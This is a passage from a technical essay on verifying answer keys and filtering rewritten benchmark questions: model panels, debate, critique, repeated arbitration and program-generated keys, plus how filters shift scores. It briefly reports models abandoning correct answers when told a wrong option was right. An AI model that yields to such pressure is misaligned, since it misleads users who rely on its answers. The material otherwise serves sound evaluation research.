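If the filter had required all seven models to agree with the key, it could have accepted a wrong key on at most one question, because at least one model answered every other question correctly. But it would also have rejected more than a third of the correct keys, because the weakest model scored only 63.2%. A panel of stronger models would reject fewer correct keys, but their mistakes would probably overlap more.

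Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, use a unanimous panel to check questions for training an AI agent that searches and summarises scientific papers. A language model writes each question and answer from a group of papers that cite one another. The software draws four verifiers at random from a pool of twenty models, and each verifier searches for evidence. The question is kept if all four judge that the answer is correct and that it is the only correct answer.

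The uniqueness check should catch faults like the one in the lithium variant, which a judge that checks only correctness would approve. Searching the literature also helps, because a paper can correct a mistake that all the models would make from memory.

Before questions reach the panel of verifiers, Zheng and colleagues filter them for difficulty. They keep a question only if the model that wrote it fails four times in a row to answer it from basic statements alone. A question with a wrong answer key can easily pass this test, because a model that reasons correctly will not give the answer in the key. The test may therefore raise the share of flawed questions among those the panel sees.

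The pool is also less diverse than its size suggests. It contains fourteen OpenAI models and six Anthropic models, including closely related models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-chat. In about 21% of random draws, all four verifiers come from one developer, nearly always OpenAI. Drawing two verifiers from each developer would prevent this, and adding models from other developers would help more.

A few shared mistakes can cause most of a panel's errors. If each of four verifiers wrongly approves 20% of flawed questions and their errors are unrelated, all four approve a flawed question only 0.16% of the time. But suppose shared mistakes lead all four to approve one flawed question in ten, and their errors on the rest are unrelated. All four then approve about 10% of flawed questions, roughly sixty times as many, even if each verifier's error rate is still 20%.

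Developers can therefore choose a panel by measured overlap instead of by company name. Each candidate model answers the seeds, and the developer counts how often two models choose the same wrong option. If two models each miss nine of the 198 seeds and their misses are unrelated, they should share fewer than one missed seed on average. Sharing six would suggest that the same questions are hard for both models, that both learned the same mistakes, or that the answer keys for those questions are wrong. An expert can read the six questions in an afternoon.

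### Structured debate

A developer can have models challenge one another's reasoning instead of taking several models' votes. In Cheng and colleagues' side study on proposed answers to competition problems, replacing a single judge with a debate among five copies of the same model raised precision from 55.1% to 92.5%.

The five copies received different instructions. One checked the algebra and formal consistency, and another checked whether each theorem applied. A third solved the problem independently, a fourth looked at boundary cases, and a fifth checked the result numerically or symbolically. For up to five rounds, each copy had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check. It could find that the evidence supported the answer, that the evidence refuted it, or that the reasoning was insufficient. The system accepted an answer only if at least three copies found it supported.

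The "insufficient" option matters because a judge limited to yes or no may reject a correct answer just because its argument is incomplete. Debate sorted every proposed answer correctly for about 35 of the 58 problems, while the single judge did so for 19. When debate rejected a correct answer, the solution was sometimes hard to check, and in other cases the copies' objections were mathematically wrong.

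As with MathQ-Verify, the precision figures depend on the share of proposed answers that are correct, which here was only 30%. In a batch of variants where 90% of the keys are correct, the same error rates would mean that about 3.7% of the keys the single judge accepts are wrong, compared with 0.4% of those that pass the debate, which is still almost a tenfold improvement. But the debate would also discard 36% of the correct keys, possibly including those for most of the hard variants.

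The result may not carry over to science questions, partly because a false step in mathematics often has a counterexample that any copy can find by calculation. Copies can't calculate from the text of the pain question that sharp pain travels along A-delta fibres. If they all have that fact wrong, they could examine the answer from five angles and find no error.

Part of the gain may also come from the debate using more calls, up to 25 per answer. Comparing it with 25 separate judgments would show how much the exchange of arguments adds.

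Debate between models can create agreement as well as test it. Nee and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and told the models that a particular wrong option was right. GPT-4o-mini abandoned its correct answer 3.9% of the time, Mistral 7B 62.2% of the time and SmolLM3-3B every time. A developer should therefore record each model's answer before the debate starts. If four of five models first answer lithium and all five end with sodium, someone should read the debate to see what changed their answers.

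Better question writers may also make errors harder for judges to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models solve problems and judge one another's solutions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions, including GPQA Diamond. Judges caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. When GPT-4o removed solutions it suspected were wrong, a 9-billion-parameter model nearly matched a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family, partly because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to find. A strong model writing variants should make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may look more convincing.

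### Criticism that an expert can check

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for questions that people can no longer solve or check in full. Models look for specific faults, and people decide only whether each alleged fault is real. An expert may need weeks to read a fifty-page proof but only minutes to check that one step fails.

A critic can claim that an answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or inconsistent, or that the argument omits too much for anyone to check it. It must support the claim with checkable evidence, such as a counterexample or two incompatible readings. A question enters the benchmark only if its author's answer survives criticism from every other model. Other models judge disputed claims, and people review them when the judges are not unanimous.

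Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, and the other seven attempted it, producing 352 questions and 2,464 answers. Human review took about 90 hours, or roughly two minutes per answer. The resulting ranking of the models correlated well with their scores on existing mathematics competitions.

Finding errors also seemed easier than avoiding them. The eight models' critiques agreed with GPT-5.4, a stronger model used as the reference for correctness, 88% to 96% of the time. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. GPT-5.4 may share some of the critics' mistakes, so the critiques' true accuracy could be lower.

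This method could catch several of the flaws that repeated answers miss. A critic could point out that lithium in liquid ammonia also gives *trans*-4-octene, and a chemist could confirm it in a textbook without solving the rest of the question. The critic could also name the two products that fit the paraphrase that lost "trans". The evaluator in repeated arbitration isn't told to look for either fault and can answer "sodium" five times without mentioning them.

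Marro and colleagues stress that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct. They compared pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Among pairs from the strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. Nearly all of those models' surviving answers may be correct, but the low rate could also be due to models making the same mistakes.

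Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a short counterexample can settle many disputes. In chemistry or biology, settling a dispute may require a measurement that appears in neither the question nor the critique. A developer could require critics to cite a source for each factual claim, so that the expert has something to check. This would not help when all the critics accept the same false statement and so raise no objection.

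The problem is harder in *UQ* (2025), a benchmark by Fan Nie, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, because it has no answer key. Its 500 questions come from the Stack Exchange websites, where nobody had answered them. The researchers screen proposed answers with validators, which are combinations of model checks. The checks look for factual and logical errors, and one has a model reconstruct the question from the answer to see whether the two fit. The validators can repeat these checks and require a majority or unanimous verdict.

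The best model's answers passed this screening on only 15% of the questions. Human reviewers then checked answers that had passed and found some to be correct. Nie and colleagues use the validators to choose which answers to send to human reviewers, who make the final judgment.

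## What the filter does to the benchmark's scores

The filter can raise the scores of models tested later, even if every accepted variant has a correct answer key. A variant passes only when the evaluator can solve it, so the filter removes sound questions that the evaluator can't solve, and these tend to be hard for other models too.

### Losing the hard questions

Suppose the evaluator reliably solves 82% of the seeds and never solves the rest, and rewriting doesn't change a question's difficulty. A tested model solves 90% of the seeds that the evaluator solves and 29% of the others. On the full set of seeds it scores 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.29, or 79%. Every accepted variant comes from a seed that the evaluator solves, so the same model scores 90% on the variants, 11 points higher than on the seeds.

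More generally, if the evaluator solves a share *s* of the seeds, and the tested model is right on a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the others, its score rises by

(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)

If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, *a* equals *b* and the filter doesn't change the score. But capable models often make the same mistakes, so *a* is usually larger than *b*. The evaluator gains the most, with its score rising from 82% to 100%.

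Real evaluators also get some questions right only some of the time. The next table assumes 1,000 sound variants of three difficulties, chosen so that the evaluator again averages 82%.

| Difficulty for the evaluator | Chance that one attempt matches | Written | Kept with 3 of 5 | Kept with all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 700 | 700 | 633 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 200 | 137 | 16 |
| Hard | 0.15 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
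| Evaluator's average on new attempts | | 82% | 92% | 97% |

The majority rule keeps 84% of these variants but discards 97 of the 100 hard ones. On the surviving variants, a new model that is much better than the evaluator can outscore it by at most eight points. A stronger evaluator lets harder variants pass, but a variant that no available model can solve will still almost never pass.

The filter also undermines a common way to judge a benchmark's quality, which is to count the questions that several models all miss. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the number that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fell from 28 to 10. They take this as a sign that fewer questions were flawed, which is reasonable because code computed the answers and no model had to solve a variant before it was accepted. Among variants that had passed repeated arbitration,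 the number of shared misses would fall even if the filter had removed only sound questions.

### The GPQA Diamond scores

Cheng and colleagues' scores do not show the rise in the worked example. The sixteen models they tested averaged 79.27% on the 198 seeds and 79.42% on the 871 variants. Nine models scored higher on the variants and seven scored lower. Kimi K2 Thinking gained the most, 3.5 points, and MiniMax M2 lost the most, 2.3 points.

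The ranking changed little. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.927. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1-high stayed first and second, while Kimi K2 Thinking moved from eighth to third and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from sixth to ninth. A high rank correlation is useful to someone who only wants to know which model is better. It doesn't measure changes that affect all models equally, since adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the order.

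An unchanged average can also hide several changes that cancel out.

| Difference between the seeds and the accepted variants | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The filter removed questions that the evaluator couldn't solve | Higher |
| Easy seeds contributed more variants than hard ones | Higher |
| Rewritten options gave away the key | Higher |
| New distractors were more tempting | Lower |
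| Models no longer recognised the question | Lower |
| Some accepted variants had wrong keys or two correct options | Lower |

Suppose that losing the hard questions adds six points to the average score, while better distractors take away two, lost familiarity takes away three and faulty variants take away one. The average stays the same, even though three points of the original score came from memorisation. It would also stay the same with no memorisation if losing the hard questions added four points, better distractors took away three and faulty variants took away one, so the two published means can't distinguish these cases.

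Memorisation could also go undetected without the filter. A GPQA paraphrase keeps the seed question's answer, and usually its options, so a model that has memorised the seed question may recognise the paraphrase and answer it correctly too.

The tested models' scores give some clues about how strongly the filter selected. None scored above 85.7% on the variants or gained more than 3.5 points, whereas the evaluator's score rises by nine points in the table above. If the evaluator was one of the sixteen models, something must have offset most of its gain, or its mistakes must have been spread unusually evenly across the questions. It is at least as likely that the evaluator was a model outside the sixteen, or one of them with different settings.

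The unchanged mean score is also slight evidence that the 15% or so of paraphrases that failed did so because the rewriting damaged them. An evaluator about as strong as the tested models would have rejected mostly hard questions, and the scores should then have risen unless something else pushed them down. A stronger evaluator would have rejected mostly damaged questions, which explains the unchanged mean without a second, offsetting effect.

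Cheng and colleagues could test this without testing the sixteen models again, because they already have each model's answers to the seeds. They could run the evaluator on the seeds too, then compare the models' scores on the seeds it passes with their scores on those it fails. A large gap would mean that selection had a large effect.

### Why the result stopped being a control

In the first version of the paper, in February 2026, Cheng and colleagues used GPQA Diamond as a control. Scores on the 2024 AIME problems had fallen by 14 points after rewriting, but rewriting might make any question harder. GPQA scores stayed flat, which seemed to rule this out, and they cited the result as evidence that rewriting does not lower scores on every benchmark.

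A control has to receive the same treatment as the set it is compared with, and the GPQA variants did not. Code computed the AIME answers, so an AIME variant could enter the set even if no model could solve it, whereas a GPQA variant could enter only if the evaluator solved it. The first version also argued that wrong labels could not explain a change in scores, because the variants had passed checks against a program. That argument applies only to the mathematics variants, but the same tables also included GPQA.

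By November 2026, Cheng and colleagues had moved the GPQA scores to an appendix and declined to use them as a control for familiarity. Their reasons are that no answer program produced the labels and that the variants are still multiple-choice. Selection by the evaluator is another reason, which they do not mention.

The conclusion about AIME does not depend on the GPQA result. Cheng and colleagues now rely on GSM8K, where the average score rose by 0.35 points, and on Beyond-AIME, where it fell by about one point. Code labelled the variants of both benchmarks, so these controls are much closer to the AIME comparison.

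### Giving each seed equal weight

The 198 seeds produced an average of 4.4 accepted variants each, but the number must have varied between seeds. If the benchmark's score is a plain average over all 871 variants, a seed with six accepted variants counts six times as much as a seed with one. Seeds that are easy for the evaluator will tend to have more accepted variants.

Suppose 150 easier seeds contribute five variants each and the other 48 seeds contribute 121 in total, for 871 variants overall. A tested model scores 88% on variants of the easier seeds and 52% on the rest. Its average over all the variants is 83.0%. If the developer first averages the variants of each seed and then averages the seeds, the score is 79.3%. The difference of nearly four points comes from the weighting, since the questions and answers are the same.

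Averaging by seed does not help when a seed has no accepted variants, because there is nothing to average. The developer should report the number of such seeds and leave them out of the original score too. In the first worked example, the score would then be 90% on both the seeds and the variants, and the apparent gain would disappear. Cheng and colleagues do not publish the counts, but if they kept at most five variants per seed, their target in mathematics, then at least 175 of the 198 seeds had accepted variants.

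Even when the seeds are matched, the filter can still select among the variants of each seed. If the evaluator accepts three variants and rejects the two with the most tempting distractors, the remaining three are easier on average than the five the model wrote. The developer can estimate this effect only by having experts review rejected variants and testing models on the ones they approve.

Variants of one seed also provide less information than the same number of separate questions, because a model that doesn't know the chemistry of alkynes will probably miss every version of the octyne question. If we assume a correlation of 0.6 between variants of the same seed, 871 variants provide about as much information as 290 separate questions. The standard error of a 79% score is then about 2.4 points, not the 1.4 points the developer would get by treating all 871 as independent.

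Computing the interval by seed fixes this. The developer draws 198 seeds at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each seed drawn. They do this several thousand times, recompute the change in score for each draw, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Cheng and colleagues compute their intervals for score changes from the differences among the sixteen models. Applied to the GPQA scores, their method gives an interval of about −0.6 to +0.9 points. This range reflects how much the change would vary with other models on the same questions, but not how much it would vary with other questions, which is the larger uncertainty for a set built from 198 seeds.

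### Whether the evaluator's own family gains

The formula for the rise in a tested model's score depends on how closely its mistakes resemble the evaluator's. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so the filter could favour models from the evaluator's developer, even if nobody intended it.

Two studies measured a related advantage that models have on benchmarks they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate a benchmark and then take all seven. The study measured each model's accuracy relative to the average of a group of reference models, first on a benchmark written by people and then on the model's own. On average, a model's relative score was 0.103 higher on its own benchmark in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, the mathematics figure equals about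 seven percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible causes:

| What the model contributed | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer keys for questions that people wrote | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions, with wording and keys from elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| A paraphrase of questions that people wrote, with their keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |

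The gains overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Most of the advantage comes from wrong answer keys that match the model's repeated mistakes. Yuan and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, instead of human annotators to measure the effect of the choice of questions, so the row for that effect is less certain than the others.

The last row is closest to a GPQA paraphrase, which keeps the answer key that experts checked. For a panel of models that averages 80%, that row amounts to 0.5 to 1.6 points. Substitutions that need a new key are closer to the first row and carry a much larger risk. No row includes the filter's own effect, because Yuan and colleagues did not discard questions that a particular model couldn't solve.

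In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models favored their own translations enough to change which model ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, translated all the texts into English and graded the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first on average across the four languages.

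Part of the advantage remained when an independent program did the grading, so that part came from the texts. In one experiment, a model that had to write a reference translation along with each text produced texts that were easier for it to translate. Gemini's error score on its Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models avoiding texts they can't translate well. An evaluator that filters variants by repeated arbitration has a similar effect, except that it removes the hard questions after they have been written.

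The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to GPQA. In the translation study, each model graded the others' work. Evaluators in repeated arbitration never do this, because a fixed key decides whether a tested model is right. Xu and colleagues also chose languages in which the models write poorly and repetitively. In widely used languages, all the models scored too close to perfect for the researchers to measure the bias.

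The GPQA scores show no clear sign of favouritism. GPT-5 wrote and judged the mathematics variants by default, so it may well have done the same for the science variants. But its score rose by only 0.1 points, and OpenAI's three models fell by 0.8 points on average. The two Kimi models rose by 2.1 points on average, mostly because of Kimi K2 Thinking, whose scores Cheng and colleagues describe as erratic on other benchmarks. Without the evaluator's name, it is unclear which model family it might favour, and changes of one or two points are well within the uncertainty from having only 198 seeds.

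To test directly whether the filter favors the evaluator's family, one could filter the same candidates twice, with evaluators from two developers, and score all the models on both sets. The evaluator's family has an advantage if OpenAI's models do better on the set that an OpenAI model filtered, and Google's do better on the set that a Google model filtered. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check in mathematics by repeating the AIME comparison with two other models writing the variants.

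If the advantage is real, a developer can reduce it by using several evaluators. Yuan and colleagues pooled benchmarks from different models, and the average self-advantage fell from 0.031 with three models to 0.008 with seven. In a filter, each evaluator could check an equal share of the variants, so no model family would be favoured on more than its share. The filter would still remove questions that are too hard for all the evaluators.

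### The opposite filter in Humanity's Last Exam

Some developers keep the questions that models fail. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred subjects, meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Contributors first submitted each question to several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

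This method keeps the hard questions that repeated arbitration loses, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, and the models' answers match the key on 85% of the correctly keyed questions and 5% of the wrongly keyed ones.

| | Sound questions kept | Wrongly keyed questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
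|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Keep what the models solve | 8,075 | 25 | 0.3% |
| Keep what the models fail | 1,425 | 475 | 25% |

The 0.3% is a best case, since an evaluator that made the same mistakes as the key would let more wrong keys through. With the opposite filter, better models increase the share of wrong keys. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, only 475 of those would remain alongside the 475 wrongly keyed ones, and half the benchmark's keys would be wrong before anyone reviewed them.

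Human reviewers therefore have to remove most of the wrong answer keys, and these questions are hard to review. Each one received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, and then a second round of approval. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so a reviewer could easily approve a clear question with a plausible but wrong solution.

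Later audits found many errors. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved.

Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 questions had wrong keys. On text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across all the text-only questions, the gains were about 8 to 12 points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, these gains imply that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had new wording or keys.

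The corrections did not change the order of the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' table of results, although they raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 7.8. As with the GPQA variants, the ranking can be stable even when the scores contain large errors.

Some of the gain may come from the method of correction. Zhai and colleagues had models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the answer key as a warning sign. Models could also propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but checking most closely the keys that models disagree with will tend to move the benchmark towards the models' answers. If the models share a mistake, an expert might overlook it or adopt it. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, but there is no sign that the correction favoured its model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points, about as much as the others.

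Small exams can also have wrong answer keys among the questions that models fail. Both errors that *Beyond Accuracy* reports came from a 25-question multiple-choice exam in high-school statistics. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order, so models that ordered them correctly lost the point.

A developer who wants hard variants with reliable keys could combine both kinds of filter, keeping only questions that the strongest available evaluator answers as expected and a few weaker models get wrong. A wrong key would then get through only if the strongest model made the same mistake. This produces questions that separate the weaker models from the strongest, but none that the strongest can't solve. For those, the developer still needs experts, who may take much longer than five minutes per question and may not reach an answer, as with the 689 unsettled questions in Humanity's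 Last Exam.

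## What program verification guarantees and repeated answers do not

When a program supplies the answer keys, no model has to solve a variant before it enters the benchmark, so the filter need not favour easy questions. But someone must first write a correct program, which is difficult or impossible for many science questions.

### One program for a family of variants

Cheng and colleagues have a language model turn each mathematics seed into three parts:

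- The template is the text of the question, with gaps for the values that can change.
- The generator is code that picks values for the gaps.
- The answer program checks that the values make sense together and computes the key.

In the triangle problem from AIME, the generator picks the outer radius *R* and the inner radius *r*, and the answer program returns 6*Rr*. In any triangle, *R* is at least 2*r*, so the program has to reject impossible pairs such as *R* = 10 and *r* = 6, for which the formula still returns a plausible 360. It should also reject *R* = 2*r*, because the triangle is then equilateral and its two centres coincide, so there is no line between them to meet the problem's perpendicularity condition.

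The model may write a wrong program, so Cheng and colleagues first test it on the original question, or seed. They enter the seed's values, *R* = 13 and *r* = 6, and reject the program unless it returns the published key, 468. This test, called seed anchoring, compares the program's output with an answer that people have already checked. If a program fails, the model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to twenty times. The model wrote a passing program on the first try for all 1,319 GSM8K seeds and 56 of the 60 AIME seeds, and on a later try for the other four AIME seeds. For Beyond-AIME, it did so on the first try for 63 of the 100 seeds and within twenty tries for 89.

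Anchoring tests the program at only one point. A program that returned 36*R* would pass because it also gives 468 for the seed, but for *R* = 14 and *r* = 5 it would return 504 instead of 420. A developer can catch such errors by checking the program against a second one written independently, or against small cases worked out by hand.

Once a program has passed, Cheng and colleagues reuse it for every later variant of that seed.

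### What the checks cost

Writing the GSM8K programs cost about $100, or 8 cents per seed. Programs for harder competition problems cost about $3,000 for 270 seeds, or $11 each. Once a program is written, generating a new variant takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

Repeated arbitration has no such initial cost, but each variant needs *K* new answers. With five attempts at the assumed ten cents each, filtering would have cost 59 to 71 cents per surviving GPQA variant. If a program for a science question cost $11, it would become cheaper than arbitration only after about 16 to 19 surviving variants. Cheng and colleagues kept 4.4 variants per seed, so arbitration might have been cheaper for their set even if programs had been possible.

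Programs save more expert time. A mathematician who approves an answer program has approved the answer key for every variant it will produce, though not the wording of each one, while a chemist's approval of an arbitrated variant covers only that question.

### How the two checks differ

| | Program verification | Repeated arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the key | Code that reproduced the seed's key | The seed's key, or a model if the answer changed |
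| Faults it tends to catch | Impossible values, code that gets the seed wrong | Wording or options that make the evaluator's answers vary |
| Faults it tends to miss | Unclear wording, code that is right only for the seed | Mistakes that the evaluator repeats |
| Effect of a weak evaluator | None on the key | Loss of sound questions |
| Same result when repeated | Yes | Not always |
| Hardest questions it can keep | Any that correct code can answer | Those that the evaluator usually solves |

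The twelve-sided polygon from the AIME variants illustrates the last row. Each corner is green or purple with equal probability, and the solver must find the chance that some rotation moves every purple corner to a place where a green one had been. A program can try all 4,096 colourings and find that 1,094 work, a probability of 547/2048 in lowest terms. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 2,595. Gemini 3 Pro solved the eight-sided seed but answered 2,685 here. With Gemini 3 Pro as an evaluator, this mistake could have led the filter to discard a sound question.

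Program verification is also easier to reproduce than a vote among repeated answers. Cheng and colleagues derive the generator's random choices from fixed identifiers, so anyone who runs the same code gets the same variants and answer keys. Votes on an arbitrated variant can change from run to run. If each attempt has a 0.6 chance of matching the key and the variant needs at least three matches in five attempts, it passes 68% of the time, so two runs of the filter would disagree about it 43% of the time. The company that runs the evaluator may also update or withdraw it.

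Arbitration has one real advantage in that the evaluator works from the finished text. If a template left out the right angle in the triangle problem, the answer program would still return 6*Rr* for a question that no longer had a single answer. An evaluator's attempts might disagree and reveal the omission. A developer can use both methods, taking the key from the program and using the evaluator's mismatches to choose which variants a person should read. The hard questions stay in as long as a mismatch leads to a review and not a rejection.

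### What the expert audits found

Of the 220 variants that the auditors accepted, 11 were restatements of their seeds, so 209 came from the generators. Finding no errors in 209 variants limits how high the error rate could plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero.

If a share *e* of all variants is faulty, the chance that *n* variants picked at random are all sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

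*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

For *n* = 209, the bound is 1.4%. If the error rate were any higher, the auditors would have found at least one fault more than 95% of the time. The same calculation produced the earlier bound of about 3% for the Putnam variants.

The 209 variants came from 149 programs, and a wrong formula in a program would probably spoil every variant made from it, so variants from the same program are not independent tests. Counting each program once gives *n* = 149 and a bound of 2.0%, which is the safer figure. Both bounds assume that the auditors noticed every fault. They apply to variants produced by the same method from similar seeds, and are little guide to programs for chemistry.

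The harder mathematics variants did much worse. Of the 2,299 candidates, 75.4% passed at first and 95.1% passed after repair. Because these variants change the question, there is usually no published answer to check the program against, so Cheng and colleagues rely on noise discrimination instead.

They sort the faults into three kinds: ambiguous wording, boundary errors and trivial inputs. A harder version of the triangle problem shows how easily ambiguous wording can arise. Cheng and colleagues replace the right angle at *I* with an angle *θ*, and for *R* = 15, *r* = 5 and *θ* = 60° their program returns 600. If the text said only that the two lines meet at 60°, a solver could also take the angle at *I* to be 120°, since crossing lines form both angles, and would then get 375. The seed problem could not have this ambiguity because perpendicular lines form four equal angles.

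A program would make a boundary error here if it treated *R* = 2*r* as a valid triangle. A trivial input would be a one-cell grid in a problem about placing chips. In both cases the formula may be correct, but the generator has picked values for which the question fails or becomes too easy.

Some harder variants still allow a form of anchoring, in which a developer checks the new program against the seed question's answer. For example, the new triangle program has to return the seed's answer of 468 when *θ* = 90°, *R* = 13 and *r* = 6. This test is available whenever the seed question is a special case of the harder one.

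### The audit that the science variants would need

Cheng and colleagues report no expert audit of the 871 GPQA variants, so there is no comparable bound on their error rate. To support the same 1.4% bound, experts would have to check 209 variants and find no faults. If they found any, they would have to check many more.

| Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Variants to audit if none is faulty | If one is faulty | If two are faulty |
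|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Auditing 209 variants, with two fifteen-minute checks each at GPQA's pay rates, would take about 105 hours and cost about $10,000, roughly a quarter of what checking all 871 would cost. Since the 871 variants are a fixed set, finding no faults in 209 chosen at random would give 95% confidence that at most ten of the 871 were faulty.

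The experts would be unlikely to find no faults in 209 variants unless very few were faulty. If 6.2% were faulty, as in the assumed batch that passed a majority vote, they should expect to find about 13. Even if 1% were faulty, they would have only a 12% chance of finding none.

Science auditors may also miss more faults than mathematicians do, because they can't always derive the answer from the question. If they caught four out of five faults, a clean audit of 209 variants would support a bound no better than 1.8%. The developer should also audit each kind of change separately. A low error rate for paraphrases is no evidence that the substitutions are sound, because paraphrases keep an answer key that experts have checked. A 5% bound for each of the three kinds would require auditing at least 177 variants in total.

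### Science questions that code can answer

Physics has the most questions of this kind. In *SciDA* (2025), a benchmark of scientific problems with changeable numbers, each question comes with a function that computes its answer. Before every test, software draws each number at random from a range that is sensible for that quantity. Because it draws the numbers independently, these ranges alone could not keep *R* above 2*r* in the triangle problem. A generator can meet that condition by picking *r* first and then a suitable *R*.

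*Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) has a model do more of the preparation, which includes reading a physics question and its solution, listing every physical quantity with a unit and a reasonable range, and proposing six new settings that use the same ideas. *TIRE* (2026) instead starts from formulas and fills them in to build physics problems.

The questions that are easiest to put into code may not be the ones a saturated benchmark needs. *ABench-Physics* (2025) contains 400 hard questions with fixed text, mostly at graduate or Olympiad level, and 100 only moderately difficult questions whose numbers software can change. This doesn't prove that hard physics questions are harder to put into code, since the 400 were chosen partly because models did badly on them. But a developer should not assume that the programmable questions are typical.

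Other benchmarks use code to grade the tested models' answers, not to produce the answer key. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), physicists supply the answers to research-level problems, and software compares them with the model's answers, which can be numbers, algebraic expressions or whole Python functions. The comparison is automatic and reliable, but if a physicist's answer is wrong, the software will grade every model against that wrong answer.

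The gap between the two tasks is sometimes small. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) also takes answers as Python functions and tests them against an expert's function. The expert's function can compute correct answers for new inputs, so the developer already has most of an answer program. The developer still needs a generator that keeps inputs within the range where the expert's derivation holds. However, some theoretical physics problems don't fit this format.

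*PHYBench* (2025) sets out conditions a physics question must meet for this kind of checking. The answer must be a single expression, such as 2*mg* + 4*mv*₀²/*l*. The text must define every variable, and the solver must not need outside knowledge or unstated assumptions. Many graduate questions fail the last condition because part of the task is knowing which effects are small enough to ignore.

In chemistry, code works well for questions about molecular structure. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds, and software can count its rings or find a given group of atoms. *MolecularIQ* (2026) has 5,111 questions of this type and a version that can generate new ones. For 4-octyne, a program could locate the triple bond and count the carbon atoms on each side, but it could not determine from the structure alone which reagent gives the *trans* alkene.

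*From Answers to States* (2026) goes further, with 5,620 questions that include predicting the products and yields of reactions. Software checks both the final answers and the intermediate steps. The molecules and reactions come from public databases and other collections prepared for each task. So the answer key for a measured yield is only as accurate as the record of the experiment, and a developer can't generate a new answer by changing the molecule.

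In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), some checks are much less certain than others. Software can confirm that a structure matches a chemical name. To check a proposed synthesis, it looks up whether the ingredients are for sale and uses another model to predict what they will form, so an error by that model becomes an error in the check. When a question does not determine a single structure, any answer similar enough to the true one counts as correct. Similarity measures of this kind normally ignore whether a double bond is *cis* or *trans*, which is the distinction the octyne question tests. For other properties of molecules, the researchers used multiple-choice questions because "no accurate oracle exists".

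In *AutoSciBench*, an AI agent devises a question, works out a method and writes code to compute the answer. The instructions forbid answers that depend on random sampling or on training a model, because a second run could then give a different result. This makes the answer repeatable, but code that uses the wrong method will return the same wrong answer every time. Because the agent doesn't start from a seed question, there is no published answer to test the code against.

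### Turning a question around

One way to get a reliable key without a program is to ask for something the seed already states. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide one number in a mathematics problem, add the original answer as a known fact and ask for the hidden number. The apple problem becomes "Alice has some apples, gives 2 to Bob and has 3 left. How many did she have at first?" The key is 5, the number given in the seed.

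The answer key is right only if the reversed question has one answer. If a seed asks for the square of 3, the reversed question asks which number has the square 9, and both 3 and −3 are correct. The text can also reveal the hidden number. One seed asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. Hiding the number 3 doesn't help, because the solver can count the names.

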